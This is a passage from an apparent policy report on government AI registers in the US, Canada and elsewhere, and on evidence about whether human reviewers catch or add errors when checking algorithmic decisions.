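OMB changed the questions it asks agencies, and the public file went from 10 fields in 2023 to 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. The 2025 form added questions about operator training and fail-safes. It dropped the questions about whether a system could act without direct human involvement, whether people were notified of it, whether they could opt out, and what the agency had done about performance gaps between demographic groups. OMB also moved common commercial products to a separate file, where agencies only tick the tasks they use each product for. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot,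 but none had to describe what data it handled or who checked its output.

Some of the changes helped. In 2024, agencies left blank about one in five required answers on who developed a system. After OMB reworded the options, the figure fell below 3%. But none of the 36 fields in the 2025 file is for an error rate, so the benefits office could complete every field without revealing that 350 of its 500 flags were on honest people.

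**Gating** means that the category an agency chooses for a use determines whether the later questions apply. In 2024, agencies had to say whether a use affected people's rights or safety, and the linked entries include 272 such uses. In 2025, OMB merged the two labels into one high-impact category that covers the same kinds of effects. Agencies put 228 of the 272 uses in that category, labeled 16 presumed high-impact but exempt, and labeled 28 not high-impact.

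The 44 make up about one in six, and some of them may well have deserved their new category, but readers can't tell which. Agencies had to give a reason for 16 of them but not for the other 28, which had moved further, and they gave no reason for 18 of those 28.

Even when agencies gave a reason for exempting a presumed high-impact use, it often explained little. The 2025 inventory contains 109 of these justifications, but only 69 different texts. The Department of Justice used one sentence, taken from the definition, for all 32 of its entries. The department's Federal Bureau of Prisons listed PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, as not high-impact, while its Office of Justice Programs listed the same tool as high-impact.

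**Overwriting** means replacing an earlier answer with a different one or a blank. The researchers examined four questions that agencies had to answer about the same uses in both years. The Justice Department supplied 89% of the answers that newly appeared, and the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. The pattern appears in three of the questions.

| Question | Uses that had to answer both times | Answers gained | Answers lost |
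|---|---|---|---|
| What data does it use? | 548 | 140 (Justice: 105) | 46 (Veterans Affairs: 34) |
| Does it use personally identifiable information? | 485 | 102 (Justice: 100) | 90 (Veterans Affairs: 76) |
| Does it have a security authorisation? | 548 | 110 (Justice: 105) | 89 (Veterans Affairs: 84) |

How much the public learned about a system depended mostly on which department ran it. In 2024, Veterans Affairs reported that its Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. A year later the department left the questions about data blank, with no sign that the system had changed.

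Some answers were blank only because they were late. After a deadline in April 2026, Veterans Affairs filled in the risk-management answers for most of its uses and moved the rest to categories that didn't require them. OMB's combined file doesn't show whether a blank answer is late, refused or no longer required.

Agencies reported established operator training for only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses, or about 41 of 227. Every Justice entry described training as in progress, and Veterans Affairs left every answer blank, so the figure doesn't show that untrained people ran the rest. But even the entries that reported training didn't explain what operators learned about interpreting or overriding the output, which someone would need to know before relying on their review.

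### What Canada's register leaves out

Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, read all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. About 86% of the systems were for government employees to use, and 44% were still in development.

The border agency's Fuzzy Search is a tool for employees, but it can have serious effects on travellers. It ranks possible matches between travellers and the agency's records, and it draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The entry explains what the software does but gives almost no information about how officers treat a match. Travellers therefore can't learn from it whether an officer may ignore a match or whether a match automatically triggers a search.

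The researchers found that departments described technical capabilities and hoped-for savings in detail but rarely mentioned training. Many entries for error-prone tasks such as classification did not mention uncertainty. The researchers conclude that the register presents AI as dependable equipment and leaves out the contestable decisions that AI feeds into. This is an interpretation of short official descriptions, and a department may train its staff well without writing about it. Still, a forum that wanted to question a department about its human reviewers would find almost nothing in the register to work from.

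A register's contents also depend on what its owner counts as AI. The immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa files so that officers can decide them faster. Lawyers complained that officers relied on the summaries and issued generic refusals. Chinook doesn't appear by name in the register, and the department maintains that it is an Excel-based tool, not an AI system. That may be accurate, but it makes little difference to applicants whether the software that condensed their files counts as AI.

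### Registers in other countries

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 records from national registers and international databases. Das and Guha sorted the questions used in these sources into 23 types of information. Every source gave a system's name and the organisation responsible, and most included a description and the stage of development. By their count, only the US asked about appeals. Only France and the US asked about outside evaluation, only the Netherlands and the US about risks, and only France and the Netherlands about the legal basis.

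These counts depend on how the researchers sorted the fields. The UK template has headings for appeals, staff training and risks, so the comparison probably understates what British bodies have to write. It is still plausible that registers are generally better at identifying a system than at helping anyone challenge it.

The US inventory covered 21 of the 23 types, but agencies completed an average of only 55% of the fields that applied. Argentina's register covered five types, with all of them filled in. A ranking by completeness alone would put Argentina first, although at the 55% rate a US entry to which every question applied would still contain 11 or 12 answers, more than twice as many as an Argentine entry.

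In 2024, the UK announced that its transparency template would become compulsory for government departments and later for more of the public sector (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024, *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*). By mid-2026, Das and Guha found 133 records in the British register, with almost every available field filled in, and 1,507 in the Dutch one, 91% of them for systems already in operation. The registers have different rules about what belongs on them, so their sizes don't show how many algorithms each government uses.

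Neither register is complete. The researchers compared both with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European database of AI in government. They could match six of its 135 British records to the UK register and nine of its 168 Dutch records to the Dutch one. Differences in naming will have hidden some matches, and the database has its own criteria for inclusion. Even so, a search of either the UK register or the database alone could miss a tool that a British agency uses.

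*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that only 18% of 135 countries required the disclosure of government algorithmic systems, based on evidence up to September 2025. This was the weakest result for any policy examined. 58% had some framework on AI transparency and explainability in general, so many governments had a position on transparency but no requirement to disclose their own systems.

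Even the 18% figure measures duties to disclose, not compliance with them. The index cites Canada among the countries with such a duty because federal departments must assess automated decision systems and publish the results. Yet only 4% of 303 automated tools in Canada had a publicly available government assessment, according to a count cited by Das, Tessono and colleagues.

The law can also require more than a list. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena explain that a 2016 French act obliges certain public bodies to publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. Under such a law, the benefits office would have to disclose something about how the tool scores claims. This is more useful to a claimant than the tool's name, but it also raises the problem of gaming.

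### A published assessment and the people it concerns

Canada's immigration department has published an unusual amount about the software that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares the software's official impact assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The software sorts applications by complexity. It can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, but only an officer can refuse a visa. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, only nine of which call for a long answer. It rates the overall impact as moderate and the impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It also describes bias tests and audit trails, but the department hasn't published many of the supporting documents. In a separate review, the National Research Council praised the model, a decision tree, for its transparency. When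 the reviewers suggested trying more complex models, the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

Applicants received none of this information in a form they could use. The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums and used software to group them into 42 topics. Three of these topics, with about 5% of the posts, concerned visitor visas. One person asked why Canada had refused a friend a transit visa for a four-hour layover. The reason given in the refusal letter was insufficient finances, although he had declared C$1,500 for the stop. Others compared waiting times, noting that the official estimate had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused visas wondered whether to apply again before the birth.

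The researchers describe three gaps between the department's account and applicants' experiences. The department knows how its model works, but applicants have to guess how much money is enough. The department describes one procedure for everybody, but applicants suspect that their nationality or country of application changes their chances. It also treats the effects as moderate and reversible, while applicants may miss a birth, a wedding or a job because of the wait.

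The comparison shows that the department published an account of how it governs the model, while applicants wanted to know why it had decided their cases as it did. The posts can't show that the software caused any refusal or delay, because officers make every refusal, people with a problem are more likely to post, and few applicants mention the algorithm.

The department may have good reasons not to publish the exact bank balance it requires, since an applicant could borrow the money for a week. It could still tell a refused applicant which of her documents fell short.

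Dipto Das led this study and the US, Canadian and worldwide ones, and three of the four used the same framework for deciding what an official record should contain. The four studies examine different documents, so their agreement is informative, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent teams would be.

### Who uses registers, and what happens next

None of these four studies measured how many people read a register or what they did afterwards. The visible users are specialists. *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, by the advocacy group New America, found that 63% of the 2024 Homeland Security entries didn't label whether the system used personal information. Reporters and researchers read the same files. Members of the public may read them too, but there is less evidence that they do.

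The news outlet 404 Media revealed Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to check people's faces and fingerprints against government records, before Homeland Security listed it in its register. The register entry, which appeared in January 2026, added the agency's own account of when agents began using the app and which safeguards were missing. FedScoop reported from the entry that agents had used the app since May 2025, and that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished its impact assessment, set up monitoring or established a way to appeal.

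An entry like this can matter because OMB attached a consequence to the requirements. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the 2024 rules already told agencies to stop using any system they couldn't bring up to minimum standards. The current rules gave them until 3 April 2026 to do so for high-impact uses.

Homeland Security published its next AI inventory update in July, months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the department supplied most of the missing risk information and moved one airport screening tool up to high-impact. But the department also moved an identity app for travellers down a category without giving a reason, and deleted from the inventory the safeguards it had previously reported. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, which carries lighter duties,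 although the tool had been in operation since September 2025.

ICE began using the Hurricane Score in 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. Das, Vashistha and colleagues found that the tool's 2024 register entry mentioned false positives and bias and described a process for contesting the outcome. The 2025 entry no longer mentioned bias and reported that the law precluded an appeal. ICE had retired the tool by July 2026.

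ICE gave no reason for retiring the tool. The deadline may have forced the decision, the tool may have worked badly, or ICE may have wanted to avoid further criticism. Nothing in the record shows that someone read the entry and took it to a forum that then acted. ICE also retired a tool for screening job applicants' CVs in the same period, again without explanation.

In other cases, agencies changed the register itself. FedScoop reported that Homeland Security had added a missing tool to its inventory, and that the Department of Transportation deleted a reference from its inventory while reporters were working on the story. Neither edit is evidence that anyone changed a system. None of these episodes shows that an entry led to a lawsuit, or to the withdrawal or correction of the system it described.

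### The case for registers

Registers can be useful even if not every entry leads to a sanction. *Government automated-decision-making*, an article on the OECD's AI website, says that registers can promote accountability and reduce the number of individual information requests officials have to answer. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena add that meaningful information can help civil society groups check whether a system is lawful and how an agency spends its money. Registers also show that a system exists, which people need to know before they can ask for a contract or an audit.

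This is the strongest argument, and even the critical studies support it. A reporter could learn about Mobile Fortify's missing safeguards without a leak or a court case. Das and his colleagues needed the government's published entries to show that 44 uses had left the top category. A register makes it easier for information to reach a forum, in the previous section's sense, even if that information is often too opaque to support a judgment.

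Registers may also push agencies to manage their own systems better. To fill one in, somebody has to find out which systems the organisation runs, who is responsible for them and whether anyone has tested them. The benefits office's director might learn this way that nobody has measured the tool's false alarms. The Canadian government also expects its register to reduce duplication between departments. But there is little direct evidence of such effects. Homeland Security's late answers could reflect new safeguards or just new paperwork. A policy analyst quoted by FedScoop wanted to know what had been happening between April and July.

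Defenders also point out that registers are new. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched some of the first in 2020, and Canada calls its 2025 version a "minimum viable product". Blank fields are forgivable in a first release. They are harder to excuse in the United States, where the inventory requirement is six years old, and newness doesn't explain why an agency would delete an answer it had already given.

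Keeping a register accurate takes staff time, and the article on the OECD's website warns that the cost can be significant. Some of the changes that Das, Vashistha and colleagues propose look less expensive. Each system would keep the same identification number permanently, old answers would stay visible, and agencies would have to explain every move into or out of the high-impact category. The researchers also want agencies to report when a human review happens, what evidence the reviewer sees, how much time and training the reviewer has, and whether the reviewer can reject the output. Canada has an early chance to adopt these ideas in its second register, which is due by the end of 2026.

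## How well human reviewers catch an algorithm's errors

Suppose the benefits office replaces its fraud tool with software that decides all 10,000 claims itself, and has officials check every decision. The software gets 2% of the claims wrong, or 200. The officials correct half of these errors, or 100, but they also overturn 5% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 490 errors. The office ends the month with 590 errors, nearly three times as many as if nobody had checked.

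To break even, the officials could add no more than the 100 errors they removed, so they could wrongly override only about 1% of the right decisions (100 of 9,800). More generally, review reduces the number of errors only if

*rate of wrongful overrides < share of errors caught × (share of outputs that are wrong ÷ share that are right).*

The table keeps the same officials and changes only the quality of the software.

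| Outputs that are wrong | Errors per 10,000 before review | Errors after review | Break-even rate of wrongful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 590 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 500 | 725 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 950 | 5.6% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,400 | 12.5% |
| 70% | 7,000 | 3,650 | None, because review always helps |

The more accurate the software, the fewer mistakes reviewers can make before their review does more harm than good. The bottom row matches the flagged cases in the office's original arrangement, where 350 of the 500 flags were false alarms. The same officials would cut the errors in this group, a twentieth of all cases, from 350 to about 183.

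Counting errors treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose all 100 corrected decisions had wrongly denied somebody money, and all 490 new errors are payments to people who don't qualify. Review is then worthwhile if a wrongful denial is at least 4.9 times as harmful as a wrongful payment, which seems plausible for a claimant who can't otherwise buy food. If a denial is ten times as harmful, the break-even rate rises from about 1% to about 10%. But if the officials instead stop 100 undeserved payments and cut off 490 people who qualify, review is even worse than the raw count suggests.

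Officials who trust the software less catch more of its errors but also overturn more of its correct decisions. To catch more errors and overturn fewer correct decisions, they need better information or better judgment.

The rate at which reviewers agree with an algorithm is therefore also weak evidence, by itself, of how well they catch its errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection watchdog, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), its analysis of flawed assumptions about human oversight. Police officers followed the tool's recommendations in 95% of cases, which the EDPS says raises questions about how independent their judgment was. If 20% of the recommendations were wrong, the officers let at least three-quarters of the errors through. If only 2% were wrong, officers who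 made no mistakes would have agreed with the tool 98% of the time, so the real officers overrode it too often.

### Too much deference, too little, or the wrong kind

Automation bias is the tendency to defer too much to an automated system despite contrary evidence. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes two kinds of reviewer mistakes. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when an official pays one of the 50 unflagged frauds. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation despite information that contradicts it, as when an official stops a payment because of two changes of address that the claimant's file explains. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system fail stop trusting it even when it is right.

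Most of the early evidence for automation bias comes from aviation and healthcare. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for it in a government setting. They asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The scores and evaluations always conflicted, so the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. Some participants were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that human experts had. If participants showed automation bias, they would be more willing to dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from the algorithm.

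| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2: 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two studies were small enough to be due to chance. In the third, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm. Around nine in ten participants rejected the score wherever it came from, so they weren't deferring to it automatically.

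That doesn't mean they were catching errors. The scenario had no right answer, and the researchers told participants the score was 95% accurate. If this were true, many of the people who ignored it would have been sacking the wrong teacher. The studies measure how much people defer to the algorithm, and a reviewer can fail by deferring too little or too much.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. In study 2, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname for about half of the participants and a Dutch one for the rest. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one. This difference was barely statistically significant, and only because the researchers had predicted its direction in advance. Nearly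 all of it came from people who thought human experts had produced the score (12.9% against 6.2%). Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the gap was one percentage point. The researchers note that this contrast between the two groups could be due to chance, and they interpret the result as selective adherence to both sources, but it is weak evidence about algorithms in particular.

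Study 3 found the reverse, with civil servants less likely to follow the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name (5.0% against 8.3%). The survey went out in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm. A third of the respondents mentioned the case themselves. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it had made officials more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. As support, they report no significant difference between the two sources among the 498 civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms. But civil servants answering a survey on a government panel may also have wanted to look unprejudiced.

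Real decisions offer some further evidence of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a study by Stevenson (2018) of Kentucky, which in 2011 made judges consider a risk score before deciding whether to detain defendants awaiting trial. Judges were more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. An overall override rate would not show this difference.

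### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

Lawmakers often want a human reviewer to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers do so in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. The researchers then used the results to train models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while the "fair" models used neither characteristic.

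The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals and showed each of them 12 pairs of applicants. For each pair, the professional chose whom to hire or lend to, and the chosen applicant's actual performance affected the professional's pay. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

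The professionals followed the fair AI no more than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's recommendations.

The AI still changed who was chosen. Without it, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Their stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three conditions, so the AI neither restrained nor strengthened their prejudices.

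Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This conclusion describes how often people followed the advice, but a reviewer can reject most of a biased system's advice and still pass on some of its bias. In this experiment, the advice had only a weak influence, yet it turned a preference for women into discrimination against them, despite an explicit warning.

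Employers rely heavily on human review. In one survey reported in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without it. In the experiment behind the article, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), participants agreed with the AI much more closely than those in the European experiment did.

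The researchers recruited 528 people online and gave them four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Two of the qualified candidates were white, and the other two were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Participants first chose without AI, and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick more people from one group than the other.

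For high-status jobs, participants without AI chose a white majority 49% of the time, and neutral recommendations made no difference. When the AI moderately favoured white candidates, the figure rose to 75%, almost exactly matching the AI's bias. The figure was 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes shifted their choices a long way towards them.

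The design made it very easy to follow the AI. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants had no strong reason to reject the recommendation, and nobody told them that the AI might be biased. The professionals in Europe had received a warning, and their applicants differed visibly in education, income and interview scores. Wilson and colleagues have therefore shown that reviewers let bias through when each individual recommendation looks reasonable, as it usually will among qualified applicants, but not that people ignore good evidence against an algorithm.

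### When adding a person makes the result worse

Results vary widely between experiments, so averages are helpful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. When the task was to choose between fixed options, as it is for most officials, the shortfall was 0.27.

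The first comparison matters to an organisation considering an AI tool for its staff. For a law that adds a person to an algorithm already in use, the relevant comparison is with the algorithm alone, and the result depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

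One set of experiments in the review shows this neatly, because the AI was right 73% of the time in two different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI alone made 27 errors in every 100 cases on both a hotel-review task and a bird task. Adding a human raised this to 31 on the hotel reviews and cut it to 10 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it can't tell the AI's mistakes from their own.

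Organisations often buy an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, which makes human oversight difficult. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that if a machine does a job better than its operator, and the operator has to judge whether it is doing the job properly, "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with experiments on generative AI and found similar averages. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The agents may have made mistakes, since the researchers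 checked only 30 papers at each stage, and many of the studies measured speed or creative quality rather than error detection. The results also vary enormously between experiments, so neither average can be used to predict what will happen at a particular benefits office.

The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. It can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, but the idea is sensible. At the benefits office, software could compare declared income with tax records while an official judged whether a claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline. The official wouldn't have to check arithmetic that the software does better.

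### Child-welfare screeners who spotted wrong scores

One of the best-known examples of reviewers resisting an algorithm's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. According to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), the county's child-maltreatment hotlines receive 15,000 calls a year, too many to investigate them all. A model uses administrative records to estimate how likely it is that an investigation would end with the child's removal from home. Call workers see this score when they decide whether to investigate.

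De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, asked whether the workers could recognise when the score was wrong. They found that the tool changed the workers' decisions, but that workers were less likely to follow it when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even where overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. When scores were too low, workers used their experience and outside information to send cases for investigation anyway.

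The call workers followed wrong scores less often, which shows that they could tell good scores from bad to some extent, even if they didn't catch every error. Reviewers need this ability if they are to remove more errors than they add. The workers had an advantage over the professionals in the European experiment because they could hear what the caller was worried about that day, while the model used past records. The professionals in the experiment had no useful information that the models lacked, because the researchers had deliberately limited the models to information that the professionals could also see.

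*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025, updated February 2026) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial in another American county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of the trial's 4,681 cases, they could choose to consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

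Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. They didn't simply investigate everybody with a high score. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from having to dig through a family's history, leaving more time to discuss what had changed since. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where workers had said they were unsure.

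The trial compared social workers with and without an algorithm, so the 21% is the benefit of giving people a tool, not the benefit of adding people to a tool that would otherwise decide alone. Grimon and Mills couldn't test the second benefit directly, because letting the algorithm decide alone was legally and practically impossible. They estimated it instead, and concluded that the teams probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, in both preventing harm and treating groups fairly. The estimate is plausible, but it depends on assumptions that the randomised result doesn't require.

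| Study | Reviewers | What they knew that the algorithm didn't | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | Nothing relevant | Followed fair and biased advice equally, and earned no more than without it |
| Wilson and colleagues | People recruited online | Little reason to prefer any qualified candidate | Mostly copied the AI's bias |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Citizens and civil servants | A written evaluation that contradicted the score | About nine in ten rejected the score |
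| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Call workers | The call, and their own experience | Followed wrong scores less often |
| Grimon and Mills | Teams of social workers | The new allegation, and the team's discussion | Fewer children went to hospital with injuries |

The studies differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove that extra information explains the results. The social workers were also experienced and were deciding about real children. But the pattern fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding on relative ability, since a person who has information the algorithm lacks is more likely to recognize when it is wrong.

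### What reviewers need

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The reviewer needs a way to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to override the system and intentions that suit the role.

The information reviewers see should include some that the algorithm didn't use. If the benefits office shows its officials only the score and the two changes of address behind it, they can do little more than guess whether the score is right. They need the claimant's file and, ideally, a chance to talk to her. The EDPS suggests having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's output, so that it can't influence their first impression. This takes longer, and it wouldn't work if officials know that every claim they review has been flagged.

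Organisations usually cut review time first, since they probably bought the software to save time. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 10,000 claims would take almost 1,700 hours a month, while reviewing the 500 flagged ones would take about 83. An office without time for the full review would do better to admit it and concentrate on cases where errors are common. The EDPS also discusses reviewing a sample of decisions, which can reveal patterns but usually comes too late for the people affected and doesn't help anyone outside the sample.

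Even a reviewer with plenty of time may stop looking for errors. An official who checks 30 decisions a day by software that is wrong 2% of the time will encounter about three errors a week. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) found in experiments that systems that gave people direct answers led them to rely on the system more over time. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Most of the experiments above lasted only a few minutes, too short to detect this effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference may grow as officials get used to algorithms that perform well, so their own finding of no automation bias may not last.

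Professional skill does not fully protect reviewers from an algorithm's errors. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. Reviewers also need to know how their tool tends to fail. The EDPS recommends showing them examples of its mistakes during training, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. The evidence for general training about prejudice is weaker. In the University of Washington experiment, participants' choices were up to 13% less stereotypical when they first took a test of unconscious bias, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

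Reviewers can have formal authority to override an algorithm but little freedom to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In interviews, professionals in the European experiment said they represented their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

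Requiring a second person to approve an override can prevent unjustified overrides, though it may well deter some justified ones. Suppose two officials at the benefits office, each with the same error rates as before, independently check the software that is wrong 2% of the time.

| Rule | Errors corrected | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| One official can override | 100 | 490 | 590 |
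| Either of two officials can override | 150 | about 955 | about 1,005 |
| Both officials must agree to override | 50 | about 25 | about 175 |

Only the last rule improves on leaving the software's decisions alone. It corrects fewer errors than a single official would, but it nearly eliminates wrongful overrides. Real officials share training and habits, so their mistakes will overlap and the gain will be smaller. The EDPS recommends two independent reviewers for critical decisions, to catch occasional mistakes and reduce individual bias. The table shows that the benefit depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree.

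Feedback is probably the condition that organisations neglect most often. The professionals in the European experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's were right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and potential biases. Ordinary experience is a poor substitute for this data because officials are more likely to hear about fraudulent claims they paid than about honest claimants they turned away.

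Airport security partly solves this problem with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. Screeners find out immediately whether they spotted them. The benefits office could do the same with invented claims whose correct answers it knows. If it included both claims the software had decided correctly and claims it had got wrong, it would learn how many errors its officials catch and how often they overturn good decisions, the two figures it needs to judge whether review does any good.

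### Making reviewers answerable for accuracy

A reviewer who has everything she needs to check an algorithm's output may still not check it. In 2000, the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described automation bias as a shortcut that ends a person's assessment of a situation too early. They attributed it partly to a belief that machines make better judgments and partly to a reluctance to put effort into checking. If effort is part of the problem, people who expect to have to justify their performance should make fewer mistakes.

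The three researchers tested the effect of accountability in a simulated flight task in which an automated aid sometimes failed. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. This is the most direct evidence that accountability can improve case review. But an earlier experiment with professional pilots, by Mosier and colleagues (1998), found no significant effect from telling pilots they were accountable. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

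Both experiments are more than 25 years old and used flight simulators, and direct replications with officials reviewing modern algorithms are hard to find. A financial stake in the outcome doesn't seem to be enough, since the European professionals' pay depended on choosing well and they still rejected advice that would have earned most of them more. However, having a financial stake is different from having to explain a decision to a questioner.

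What reviewers are held accountable for probably matters more than whether they are held accountable at all. Staff working on Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, had performance targets that put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy. The EDPS reports that many staff processed the notices without proper review. To encourage accuracy at the benefits office, a manager would have to ask reviewers about both the frauds they paid and the honest claimants they turned away, including those who never complained.

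## Whether explanations help reviewers and the people affected

An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output. Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations help reviewers, but courts and legislators have done more to shape the explanations that organisations must give the people affected.

### Two ways to explain one flag

Suppose the office's tool adds up points and flags any claim that scores 60 or more. One claimant scores 62.

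| What the office recorded | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score for every claim | 20 |
| Two changes of address in six months, at 14 points each | 28 |
| New bank account | 12 |
| Lower declared income than last year | 9 |
| Eight years of earlier claims without a problem | −7 |
| **Total** | **62** |

This table explains the flag by showing each factor's weight, which is how far it pushed the score up or down. The weights are exact because the tool calculates the score as a simple sum. For a more complex model, techniques such as LIME and SHAP estimate the weights after the model has produced its answer.

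A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. This claim would have passed if the office had recorded one change of address instead of two, which would have lowered the score to 48. It would also have passed if the claimant had kept her old bank account (50) or if her income hadn't fallen (53). All three explanations are true, and the office chooses which one to send her. If it recorded a single move twice by mistake, only the first explanation would lead her to the error.

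Both kinds of explanation describe how the tool reached its score. Neither shows whether moving twice is good evidence of fraud.

### What reviewers did with explanations

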